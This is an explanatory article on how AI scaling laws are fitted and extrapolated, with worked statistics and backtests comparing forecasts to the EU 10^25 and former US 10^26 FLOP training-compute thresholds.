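# Extrapolating AI scaling trends beyond observed training compute, and the place of regulatory compute thresholds in forecasts

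## Training compute, scaling fits and the two thresholds

Large AI models, including the language models behind chatbots, get their abilities from training. A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer feeds text to the model and repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model predicts the next piece of text well. Since about 2020, researchers have fitted curves that relate the number of arithmetic operations used in training to the quality of the finished model. Developers use such curves to plan models they have not yet built, and forecasters extend them to guess what much larger models might do. Regulators have also used the number of training operations to single out models. A European law sets a threshold at 10^25 operations, and an American executive order, since revoked, set one at 10^26. Both thresholds now appear in forecasts too.

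### Counting the arithmetic

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, whereas a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a study of how regulators use these totals, uses Nvidia's A100, a chip for AI data centres, as an example. One A100 can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that pace it would need roughly a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP, which is why developers train on thousands of chips at once. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^26 is one order of magnitude above 10^25, and 10^22 is three below it.

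For language models there is a shortcut that needs no knowledge of the chips:

C ≈ 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or parts of words. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) explain the 6 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. To process one token, the model performs two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. The formula omits some operations that increase with the length of text the model reads at once, but these are a small share of the total unless the text is very long relative to the model's size. Some newer designs, called mixture-of-experts models, use only part of their parameters for each token. For these models, *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual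 training data, counts only the active parameters in N.

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, after training its 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports. That is 3.8 times the EU threshold and about 38% of the American one.

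The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, also estimates training compute from hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. Meta used up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and at that scale each chip performed about 400 trillion operations per second, or 41% of its peak. If the whole run had gone at that rate, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would have taken about 67 days.

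Neither method is exact. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues put the training compute of Google DeepMind's Gopher at 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, while *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists it at 5.46 × 10^23. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30%. An error of that size is about a tenth of an order of magnitude, which is small by the standards of this subject, but it can change which side of a legal threshold a model falls on.

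The European Commission wants the training compute total to include nearly all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training text that is not public. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first run on next-token prediction, partly because existing scaling laws relate performance to pre-training compute alone. In 2024, they could also point out that fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute as pre-training, so the choice made little difference. The choice matters more as post-training grows, because the legal total then no longer matches the pre-training compute plotted on scaling curves.

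### What a scaling law is

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to compute, model size or data. Performance here nearly always means the training loss, the model's average error at predicting the next token. A model that gave the correct token a probability of 100% every time would have a loss of zero. Researchers often measure the loss on text kept out of training instead, but the two losses are nearly equal when a model never trains on the same text twice.

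The usual form is a power law, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, writes with a floor:

L(C) = L∞ + A / C^α

L is the loss, and L∞ is the floor, the loss that would remain however much compute was used, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A sets the size of the part above the floor, and the exponent α sets how fast that part shrinks. In practice α is small. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a version without a floor and found an exponent of about 0.050 when they split compute between model size and data in the way they judged best. With that exponent, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and twice the compute lowers it by a little over 3%. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that, for model size and data, each doubling lowers the loss by only a few per cent.

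Charts of these laws put compute on a logarithmic axis, where each step of equal length multiplies compute by ten. One reason is mathematical. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log(L − L∞) = log A − α log C

which is a straight line with slope −α, and the eye judges a straight line far better than a curve that flattens. (It is straight only if one subtracts the right floor, and the floor is itself an estimate.) The other reason is plain room on the page. Suppose an ordinary axis one metre long that runs from zero to 10^26. Llama 3.1 405B would sit at 38 centimetres. Google's PaLM, which *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* puts at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, would sit at 2.5 centimetres and OpenAI's GPT-3, at 3.14 × 10^23, at 3 millimetres. An experimental run of 10^22 would be a tenth of a millimetre from the edge. A logarithmic axis spreads all of these out, at a price: the step from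 10^25 to 10^26 looks no longer than the step from 10^21 to 10^22, although it stands for ten thousand times as much computation. A short dotted extension at the right of such a chart is a very large claim.

A single curve against compute also hides a choice, since a developer can spend the same compute on a bigger model or on more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, therefore wrote the loss in two variables:

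L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is the floor. The second term is the penalty for having only N parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on only D tokens. A and α have new values here. The best split between parameters and tokens is the one that gives the lowest loss for a fixed 6ND, and models that follow it are called "compute-optimal". Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They attributed part of the difference to the earlier team's use of one learning-rate schedule (the plan by which the adjustments shrink during training) for runs of every length. To test their finding, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion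 tokens, on the same compute budget as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, and Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks.

The same amount of compute therefore produced two rather different models. A curve of loss against compute describes one training method, and it can shift when the method changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* accordingly treats a scaling law as "a local empirical model". Kaplan and colleagues were similarly cautious, writing that they had no solid theoretical understanding of their laws and that without one it was difficult to say when the laws could be trusted.

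### Loss and task performance

Forecasters and lawmakers care mainly about task performance, meaning a benchmark score or another measure of what a model can do, rather than training loss for its own sake. Scores also behave differently from loss, since a multiple-choice score starts near guessing and cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot follow a single power law throughout. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* notes that existing scaling laws typically predict only loss.

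Forecasting benchmark scores from loss requires a second curve. For a benchmark of science questions called ARC Challenge, Meta's researchers first fitted a line from training compute to the loss on the correct answers, then an S-shaped curve from that loss to the percentage of questions answered correctly. Either step can fail, so even a perfect projection of the loss can lead to a wrong forecast of the score. Kaplan and colleagues warned early on that smooth improvement in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". This is important for regulation because Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), start from the premise that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, base their argument on links from compute to loss, from loss to capabilities and from capabilities to risk, but they concede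 that compute is a crude proxy for capabilities and a cruder one for risk.

### Observed range, extrapolation and backtest

The observed range of a scaling law is the span of training compute covered by the models it was fitted to. Extrapolation means using the fitted curve to predict values outside that range. Almost every practical use of a scaling law is an extrapolation, because the aim is to learn about an expensive training run from cheap ones.

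In a typical case, Meta's researchers trained small models on budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP and found the best split between model size and training data at each budget. They then extended the fit to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, some 3,800 times their largest run, which gave a model size of 402 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues extrapolated less far. In one of their three methods, they used runs of up to 3 × 10^21 FLOP to choose a model size for Gopher's budget, which was a little under 200 times larger. Kaplan and colleagues do not report the total compute of their largest run, but their biggest model had 1.5 billion parameters, and at the standard length of training the formula above gives about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP.

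| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude from 10^25 | Orders of magnitude from 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest in Kaplan and colleagues (estimate) | 1.2 × 10^21 | 3.9 below | 4.9 below |
| Largest fixed-budget runs in Hoffmann and colleagues | 3 × 10^21 | 3.5 below | 4.5 below |
| Largest small run in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 10^22 | 3.0 below | 4.0 below |
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 1.5 below | 2.5 below |
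| PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 | 0.6 below | 1.6 below |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.6 above | 0.4 below |

Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from the straight line within their observed range, but they calculated that their extrapolation would eventually fail because their laws for loss against compute and loss against data could not both hold forever. Under their recipe, data grows slowly as compute grows, so the loss of a model short of data could fall only as compute to the power −0.03, while the compute law predicted −0.05. At some point the predicted loss would drop below what the data allowed. They put this crossing at around 10^24 FLOP, give or take an order of magnitude, and expected their laws to break down there or earlier. Llama 3.1 405B used roughly forty times that much compute. The crossing depended on the recipe, so a limit calculated this way can be a poor guide to where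 models stop improving, even when it follows correctly from the formulas. If data grows with the square root of compute, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, the same calculation gives an exponent of about −0.048, and most of the conflict disappears.

A backtest is a quicker way to check an extrapolation than waiting for the next large model. It fits the curve to smaller models only and compares the predictions with results from larger models already trained. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) did this with the runs behind the Hoffmann formula. The formula describes the data well when fitted to all the runs. It predicts the larger runs less well when fitted only to the smaller ones, and the errors grow as the gap in compute widens, so a good fit to existing runs doesn't guarantee good predictions for larger ones. All of the runs used less than a thousandth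 of 10^25 FLOP, so the backtest doesn't show how large the error would be at the legal thresholds.

### The two legal figures

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A model with such capabilities is classified as a model "with systemic risk", and its provider has further duties.

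US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Federal Register, 2023). This threshold was to apply until the Secretary of Commerce set other technical conditions. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025).

The two legal thresholds, 10^25 and 10^26, are one order of magnitude apart, and both are well above the compute of the small runs used to fit the scaling laws above. What can a forecaster infer from a fitted curve at 10^25, at 10^26 and beyond, and do the thresholds correspond to any feature of the curve?

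## Why a close fit does not by itself justify a projection

Meta's small training runs ended at 10^22 FLOP, three orders of magnitude below the EU threshold and four below the US one. A curve extrapolated that far can be wrong because the data are noisy, the curve has the wrong shape, or the trend changes beyond the largest run, and the usual error bars account only for the noise.

In an example with invented numbers, seven models trained with the same recipe used 10^21, 10^21.5, 10^22 and so on up to 10^24 FLOP. They take a benchmark scored from 0 to 100%. The best straight line through their scores against the logarithm of compute passes through 50% at 10^22.5 FLOP and rises 12 points for every tenfold increase in compute. The scores typically fall about 3 points above or below the line. The largest model is one order of magnitude below 10^25 FLOP and two below 10^26. What would a model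 trained with 10^26 FLOP score?

### Scatter around the line

Statisticians answer such questions with a prediction interval, a range that should contain the new result with a stated probability, usually 95%. Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response*, a page from a university statistics course, gives the standard formula for a straight line. The variance of the prediction error is

s²(1 + 1/n + (x* − x̄)² / Sxx)

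Here s is the residual error, the typical distance of the models from the line (3 points), and n is the number of models. x* is the logarithm of the new model's compute, and x̄ is the average logarithm for the fitted models (22.5). Sxx is the sum of the squared distances of the fitted models from that average (7).

The 1 in the bracket stands for the new model's own scatter, which more data cannot remove. The 1/n is the uncertainty about the height of the line. The last term comes from uncertainty about the slope, since a small error in the slope changes the prediction only slightly near the middle of the data but more further out. To get the interval, one takes the square root and multiplies it by a factor that depends on n − 2, because the line's height and slope are both estimated from the data. For seven models and a 95% interval, the factor is 2.57.

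The interval is then about ±8 points at the centre of the data, ±11 at 10^25 and ±13 at 10^26. It is only about 60% wider at 10^26 than at the centre, even though the two are three and a half orders of magnitude apart.

It is mild because the formula assumes a straight line. Penn State lists linearity among the conditions for using the formula, along with independent, normally distributed errors of equal variance, and says the new value must lie within the scope of the model. A forecaster who applies the formula at 10^26 is therefore using it outside those conditions. *Prediction and Robustness*, another set of course notes, warns that there is no evidence that the linear relationship continues outside the observed range.

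### The choice of curve

A straight line is an odd choice for a score that cannot exceed 100%. A logistic curve, the S-shape that statisticians often use for percentages, is an obvious alternative:

score = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.48(x − 22.5)))

The 0.48 gives the curve the same slope at its centre as the line, 12 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, and both pass through 50% there. The two differ by less than one percentage point across the range of the seven models.

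| Training compute (FLOP) | Straight line | 95% interval around the line | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22.5 | 50% | ±8 | 50% |
| 10^24 | 68% | ±9 | 67% |
| 10^25 | 80% | ±11 | 77% |
| 10^26 | 92% | ±13 | 84% |
| 10^27 | 104% | ±15 | 90% |

The two projections are 8 points apart at 10^26, and the line passes 100% before 10^27. The line must therefore fail by 10^27, but it may still hold at 10^26, where it predicts a possible score of 92%.

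If the logistic curve is the true one, the best straight line through its values for the seven models misses those values by less than 0.2 points, while the models scatter by 3 points. Reliably telling the two shapes apart would take several thousand models, so in practice no data from inside the range can show which is right.

With only seven models, the interval at 10^26 is wide enough to include the logistic curve's 84%. Adding models narrows the interval by reducing the sampling error, but it doesn't reduce the error from fitting the wrong shape. Suppose the logistic curve is true and a researcher fits a line to seventy models, ten at each level of compute. The line would forecast about 91% at 10^26, give or take 6.5 points, so the true curve would lie at the bottom edge of the interval. Roughly half of all new models at that level of compute would score below an interval that should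 contain 95% of them.

Researchers who fit real scaling laws face the same choice and often make it for reasons other than the data. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law papers, finds that most fit some kind of power law, and that the exact form may come from intuition, earlier results, existing code or whatever data are available. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), which studies training with fewer digits per number, states that several forms are likely to fit reasonably well and that ease of interpretation is an important reason to prefer one. *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* (2026) compares four candidate curves on seven data points, the same number as in the invented example. It uses the Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes each extra constant, with a correction for small samples. The penalty is a sensible way to keep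 a complicated curve from being chosen only because it is flexible, but it would not help with the line and the logistic curve, because both have two constants and receive the same penalty.

Even within one family of curves, close fits can give very different predictions. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, show this for power laws with a floor. The usual fitting procedure starts a search from many initial guesses and keeps only the best result. Their procedure divides the possible values of the constants into boxes, calculates the smallest error that any curve in each box could achieve, and discards the boxes where that error is too high. It can therefore bound the predictions of every curve that fits nearly as well as the best. On an artificial data set, they found two curves that were both within 1% of the lowest possible fitting error. At 300 times the compute of the largest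 run, the two curves disagreed by a factor of 74.6 about the compute needed to reach a given loss.

They also fitted the five-constant Hoffmann formula to four real sets of training runs. At the same distance, curves that fitted at least as well as the one from the standard procedure differed by factors of 14 to 146 in compute. The standard procedure's error was 2% to 180% above the minimum, so a better search would narrow the spread between the curves. It is unclear how much would remain, because certifying the spread at such fine tolerances needed more computing power than they had. One of the four sets is Meta's. If its largest run was 10^22 FLOP, extrapolating 300 times further reaches 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still half an order of magnitude below the EU threshold and one and a half below the American one.

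Disagreements of this size about compute correspond to much smaller disagreements about loss. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05, 75 times the compute lowers the loss by about a fifth. A forecaster can therefore predict the loss at 10^26 more precisely than the compute needed to reach a given loss, and a regulator setting a threshold needs something closer to the second estimate.

Much of the ambiguity comes from the floor. Over a limited range, a curve that approaches a high floor quickly looks much like one that approaches a low floor slowly, and *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that an error in the floor distorts the estimated exponent. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), a study of training methods, fitting a single power law to real runs gave a different exponent for each assumed floor. The single power law in its comparison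 has a floor of 1.042, while a two-segment curve fitted to the same runs has a floor of about 0.106.

Observed data can sometimes distinguish between curves, because loss is usually less noisy than a benchmark score and some shapes differ visibly even over a short range. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) compared power laws with exponential curves, which flatten much sooner. For loss against the amount of data, the power law's mean squared error was 50 to 100 times smaller in every case. For loss against model size, it was 5 to 100 times smaller, with one exception. That is good evidence against an exponential, but it doesn't separate a power law from similar curves that diverge from it beyond the observed range. The paper treats the accuracy of power-law extrapolation over several orders of magnitude as an important question.

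### Breaks beyond the data

So far the true curve has kept one shape throughout. It might also change direction. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for curves that do, borrowing a form that astrophysicists commonly use. With a single break it reads

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is the loss or error rate, and x is the compute or other quantity being scaled up. The first part is an ordinary power law with floor a and exponent c₀. The bracket adds a break at d, where c₁ is the change in the exponent and f is how gradual that change is, with smaller values giving a sharper bend. On a log-log chart with the floor subtracted, the result is two nearly straight segments joined by a curve. Each additional break requires multiplying by another bracket.

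The bracket also shows why a break beyond the range of the data usually has no visible effect within it. When x is well below d, x/d is small, and raising it to the power 1/f makes it smaller still if f is below 1, so the whole bracket is practically equal to 1. If the exponent doubles from 0.05 to 0.10 at a break at 10^25, with f = 0.2, the break changes the part of the loss above the floor by one part in ten million at 10^24 and lowers it by 11% at 10^26. With a much more gradual bend, f = 1, the change at 10^24 is about half a per cent. A researcher with very clean measurements might notice that, but only as a slight curvature, which a different floor could explain just as well.

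In the invented example, a sharp break at 10^24.5 that halved the slope would lower the score at 10^26 from 92% to 83%. The logistic curve gives almost the same score for a different reason, and the seven models' results would look the same in either case. A break can also make the slope steeper. On many benchmarks, scores stay flat while models are too small to do better than guessing, then rise steeply, so a projection from the flat stretch would be far too low.

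Caballero and colleagues tested how close to a break the data must come to predict what follows it. They trained a tiny model to add four-digit numbers, using between 144 and 1,008 training examples, and averaged more than a thousand runs at each size. The error began to fall much more steeply at around 415 examples. To predict the later results accurately, they needed points from runs with at least 720 examples, well past the break. They then simulated the fitted curve without noise, which imitates averaging an infinite number of runs, and still needed points up to 415. Repeating the small runs therefore could not make up for the missing larger ones. They conclude that if a sharp enough break lies far enough beyond the data, there is currently no way to extrapolate past it.

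This experiment was very small. Each run took under two hours on one Nvidia V100, an older and slower chip than the A100. Even an A100 at full speed could perform only 2.2 × 10^18 operations in two hours, which is 6.6 orders of magnitude below the EU threshold and 7.6 below the American one. The result is evidence that such breaks exist and of what it takes to extrapolate past them, but it does not show where the breaks in large language models lie, if there are any.

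In the comparison by Caballero and colleagues, the broken formula extrapolated best on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks, but the points they used for fitting generally included the region around a break. The formula is good at continuing a curve when the bend is already in the data. With enough segments, it can also follow any smooth curve, so a close fit is weak evidence that its breaks are real. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fitted both a one-break curve and a simpler power law for the logarithm of accuracy to the same runs. On models with up to 6.7 times more compute than any in the fit, each form predicted better on six of twelve benchmarks. Their largest models used about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, 2.4 orders of magnitude below the EU threshold and 3.4 below the American one.

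*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to several quantities at once, such as model size, data and training steps, so that the position of a break along one of these can depend on the others. Runs that cover the break at one model size may therefore miss it at another.

### When a projection is justified

Extrapolating far beyond the observed range can still be justified. Physicists measure a radioactive sample for a short time and forecast how much will remain thousands of years later. They can do this because every atom of a given isotope has the same fixed chance of decaying each second, so the decay curve must be exponential. They only need the measurements to estimate one constant, the decay rate.

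The best justification for a projection is a known mechanism that fixes the shape of the curve, and scaling laws mostly lack one. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that a fitted power law "summarizes a regime; it does not identify the mechanism by itself." Partial knowledge helps a little. For instance, the 100% ceiling rules out the straight line at 10^27, but it does not help choose between 84% and 92% at 10^26. It is also fairly easy to supply a mechanism after the fact. The research organisation METR sees exponential growth over time in measurements of the length of task that AI models can complete. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-curve to those measurements instead, and supports it with a theory in which the gains from more data and larger models levelled off while better reasoning kept overall progress going for a period. That theory may or may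 not be right. A theory of this kind starts to justify a projection once it has predicted something its authors had not already seen.

Without a mechanism, the next best support for a projection is a record of successful backtests over the same distance, measured as a ratio of compute. A success at 6.7 times the largest fitted run covers only 0.8 of an order of magnitude, so it is weak evidence for a projection across three. In the invented example, the projection to 10^26 reaches two orders of magnitude past the last model. A backtest over that distance would fit a line to the three smallest models, at 10^21 to 10^22, and predict the score at 10^24. With three points, the 95% interval for that prediction is about ±140 points, so every possible score would pass. A meaningful backtest over two orders of magnitude needs many more models or a much wider range of them, and preferably several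 separate series, since one success may be luck.

Forecasters can also replace the textbook interval with one based on past errors. Most scaling-law methods produce a single estimate with no range around it, as *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on the histories of many earlier training runs, so it learned how widely results vary without assuming any formula for the curve. Given the first fifth of a new run, the network produced 80% intervals that contained 77.6% of the later scores, so they were about as reliable as claimed for a fivefold extrapolation.

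A backtest is relevant to a projection only if the data, model design and training method stay the same. Hu and colleagues fitted logistic and broken curves that predict a model's benchmark score from its loss, using models with up to 1 billion parameters. These are small models, and one with a billion parameters would need about 1.7 quadrillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. The curves did fairly well on new runs that differed only in their random starting point. On models from two other families, with different data, sizes and in one case a different design, the errors were around four times larger, even though the researchers used the true loss as the input. The requirement that methods stay the same is hard to meet over a long extrapolation, because developers change their methods as they scale up. Hoffmann and colleagues' advice to train smaller models on more text was one such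 change.

These conditions are not equally important. A known mechanism or a long enough record of backtests can make up for the lack of the other, as backtests do in much of engineering. Both require an unchanged recipe, but an unchanged recipe alone does not guarantee that the trend will continue.

Papers and charts often report R² instead, the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for. It equals 1 when the curve passes through every point. In the invented example, R² is 0.96 for the straight line and within a hundredth of that for the logistic curve, yet the two curves disagree by 8 points at 10^26. The calculation uses only the models already in the fit, so R² gives no information about why the curve has its shape, how earlier projections turned out, or whether the next model will follow the same recipe. Spacing the seven models a full order of magnitude apart, with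 the same slope and the same 3 points of scatter, would raise R² to 0.99 without improving the fit.

R² is more informative when calculated on runs kept out of the fit. *Scaling Laws for Precision* uses this held-out R² to choose between formulas, and two of its power-law candidates score 0.71 and 0.75. For its main charts, the paper fits and plots the same data, which it describes as standard practice for scaling laws.

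## Experiments that extrapolate training loss

Extrapolation has worked best for training loss. Researchers have fitted curves to small runs and predicted the loss of larger ones to within about 1%, in one case across a hundredfold increase in compute. Even the larger runs used much less compute than either of the two legal thresholds.

### Early fits and their corrections

Kaplan and colleagues advised favouring bigger models, and Hoffmann and colleagues later advised increasing model size and data equally. Each team based its advice on curves that fitted its own runs well. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) notes that early language models had too little training data because developers followed Kaplan and colleagues' advice. It reports that Porian and colleagues traced the disagreement in 2024 to choices that mainly affect small models, such as which parameters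 to count, how slowly to raise the learning rate at the start, and whether to tune the training settings separately at each size.

Hoffmann and colleagues' fit of the five-constant formula also contained errors, which Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found in 2024 when they tried to replicate it. The familiar advice to use about 20 training tokens per parameter still held after the correction, and *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) cites the replication as support for it. Chinchilla, the model that tested this advice, was trained with a compute budget 1.2 orders of magnitude below the EU threshold and 2.2 below the American one.

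### A forecast made in advance

Most tests of scaling laws are backtests, so the researchers could have known the results when they chose a formula. For *Predict before you train*, Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) fitted their curve before they trained the large models. Their models sort jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions, into 210 categories, so the loss measures errors in classification rather than in predicting text.

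They trained small models at ten compute budgets from 3 × 10^15 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP. For each combination of budget and model size, they tried several learning rates and random starting points and kept the lowest loss, which left 136 points. They fitted the Hoffmann formula to these points and used it to predict the loss of five larger models.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the largest fitted budget | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Error |
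|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 × 10^19 | 5 | 0.7807 | 0.7859 | −0.66% |
| 3.0 × 10^19 | 10 | 0.7732 | 0.7706 | +0.34% |
| 5.7 × 10^19 | 19 | 0.7678 | 0.7675 | +0.04% |
| 1.1 × 10^20 | 37 | 0.7633 | 0.7634 | −0.02% |
| 3.4 × 10^20 | 113 | 0.7567 | 0.7583 | −0.22% |

The mean absolute error was 0.26%, and the largest error was on the model closest to the fitted range. The errors did not grow with distance from that range, but five models are too few to show much about how errors grow in general.

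The multiple of 113 overstates how far the test extrapolated. In the fitted formula, the data term makes up about 97% of the largest model's predicted loss, and data grew only about threefold, from at most a billion jets in the small runs to three billion for each large model. But the forecast held up even though the large models went through their data nearly three times and processed 32 times as many jets per update as the small runs, which never repeated a jet.

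The extrapolation also held up even though Uslu and colleagues could not determine the floor of the loss, since any value from 0 to about 0.2 fitted their small runs almost equally well. Lourie and colleagues show that this makes predictions less certain further from the data. They fitted a curve to the losses of language models with 4 to 34 million parameters and successfully predicted the loss of one with 268 million, which takes about sixty times the compute of the largest fitted model if data grows in step with size. When they repeated the fit on independent samples of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged further out, because each sample gave a different floor.

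Even the shorter forecast took a lot of tuning. When Lourie and colleagues tried only 4 combinations of training settings at each model size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 combinations they could see one, but it extrapolated weakly, and they needed 256 for an accurate one. Small models are unusually sensitive to their training settings, so poorly tuned small runs can give a misleading curve.

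### Two formulas on the same runs

The Hoffmann formula has separate penalties for limited model size and limited data, so doubling the data lowers the predicted loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. Videau and colleagues found that this was not true of the runs they examined, where extra data helped large models more. Their formula, which they call Skaling, raises the sum of the penalties to a power k:

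L = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k

At k = 1 this is the Hoffmann formula. A value below 1 links the two penalties, as Kaplan and colleagues had done in an earlier and more restrictive form. Take k = 0.5 and suppose that more data cuts the data penalty from 8 to 1. In a large model with a size penalty of 1, the part of the loss above the floor falls from √9 to √2, or by about 1.6. In a small model with a size penalty of 8, it falls from √16 to √9, or by 1. The Hoffmann formula would predict a fall of 7 for both. (These numbers are invented, but on the two main sets of runs the fitted k was between 0.31 and 0.45.)

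Videau and colleagues' main data were 404 training runs from *Predictable Scale* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which trained about a thousand language models. The 404 runs used between 1.6 × 10^18 and 4.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Videau and colleagues sorted them into 14 groups by the number of training tokens per parameter, held out the eight runs with the most compute in each group, and fitted every formula to the rest. On the 112 held-out runs, Skaling had an average error of 0.60%, compared with 2.34% for the Hoffmann formula and 0.80% for Farseer, a nine-constant formula that Li and colleagues had proposed for these data. The Hoffmann formula had fitted the observed range well, with an R² of 0.995.

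Videau and colleagues had studied these runs before they settled on their formula, so an independent test provides stronger evidence. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) report one in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, from a European project to build open language models. They fitted both formulas to models with up to 983 million parameters and predicted the loss of a model with 1.7 billion. The typical error was 0.0056 for Skaling and 0.0174 for the Hoffmann formula, or roughly 0.3% and 0.9% of the loss. Skaling was again more accurate, but the predicted model was less than twice the size of the largest model used in the fit.

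Skaling's advantage is less certain when extrapolating further. On three runs of about 10^22 FLOP from their own collection, Videau and colleagues report errors of 0.70% for Skaling and 5.17% for the Hoffmann formula. On the seven largest runs from Li and colleagues, the errors were close, at 2.31% and 2.46%. Videau and colleagues then fitted both formulas using only differences in loss between pairs of runs, which cancels out the floor. This cut the Hoffmann formula's error on the seven runs to 0.79%, lower than Skaling's error with either method. Much of the Hoffmann formula's error there seems to have come from a badly estimated floor. On measurements from Hoffmann and colleagues' original runs, the fitted k was 0.77 and the two formulas did about equally well.

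Li and colleagues had reported better results for those large runs with their own formula and fitting method. They predicted the loss of a model with 25.1 billion parameters to within 0.47%. They also measured how the error depends on the gap between the largest model they fitted and the model they predicted. Their error on models with 6.4 billion parameters was 0.06% when they fitted models with up to 5.4 billion, and ten times larger when they stopped at 1.9 billion.

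Formulas with similar errors in loss can still imply very different ratios of training tokens to parameters. Videau and colleagues used the 404 runs to calculate the best ratio at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU threshold. The Hoffmann formula gave about 380 tokens per parameter, and Skaling gave between 20 and 40. Videau and colleagues describe this extrapolation as one order of magnitude beyond the data, but 2 × 10^25 FLOP is 3.7 orders above the largest of the 404 runs. They also find that the best ratio falls as compute grows, while Li and colleagues, working from the same collection of runs, predict that it rises.

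### Why the loss is so regular

Measured loss is much less noisy than a score on a thousand-question test, partly because it is averaged over far more data. Ajroldi and colleagues measured loss on about 840 million held-out tokens. If the losses on single tokens were independent and had a standard deviation of about 3, the average would typically vary by only about 0.0001 by chance. A model that gets half of a thousand questions right can score a percentage point or two higher or lower by luck.

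Averaging removes noise, but it doesn't explain why the underlying curve should be smooth. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, describe a simple model in which it is. The data contain a long list of features, ranked from common to rare. A model learns each feature the first time it meets it, and until then the feature adds a fixed amount to the loss. After D independent examples, a feature with probability q is still missing with probability (1 − q)^D. Each feature's contribution disappears in a single step, but the steps come at different times, so the expected total falls smoothly. If the frequency of the feature at rank r falls as r^(−ζ) and its contribution to the loss as r^(−β), the loss above the floor falls approximately as

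D^(−(β − 1)/ζ)

which is a power law. With ζ = 1.25 and β = 1.35, for example, the exponent is 0.28, the value that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted for data.

This is a possible mechanism, but it is of limited help in extrapolation. The power law continues only if features too rare to appear in the small runs follow the same two rates as the common ones. If the list of features is finite, the loss above the floor eventually shrinks much faster than a power law. The model also assumes that one example is enough to learn a feature, which may not hold in real training.

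The other reason for the good record is that the researchers kept most of the recipe fixed, so each success is evidence only about the recipe tested. Even differences in tuning may matter. Videau and colleagues suspect they partly explain why k varies between collections of runs.

### Distance from the thresholds

| Test | Largest predicted run (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude below 10^25 | Orders of magnitude below 10^26 |
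|---|---|---|---|
| Lourie and colleagues (estimate at 20 tokens per parameter) | 9 × 10^18 | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| Uslu and colleagues | 3.4 × 10^20 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Ajroldi and colleagues | at most 3.1 × 10^21 | at least 3.5 | at least 4.5 |
| Videau and colleagues, 112 held-out runs | up to 4.1 × 10^21 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
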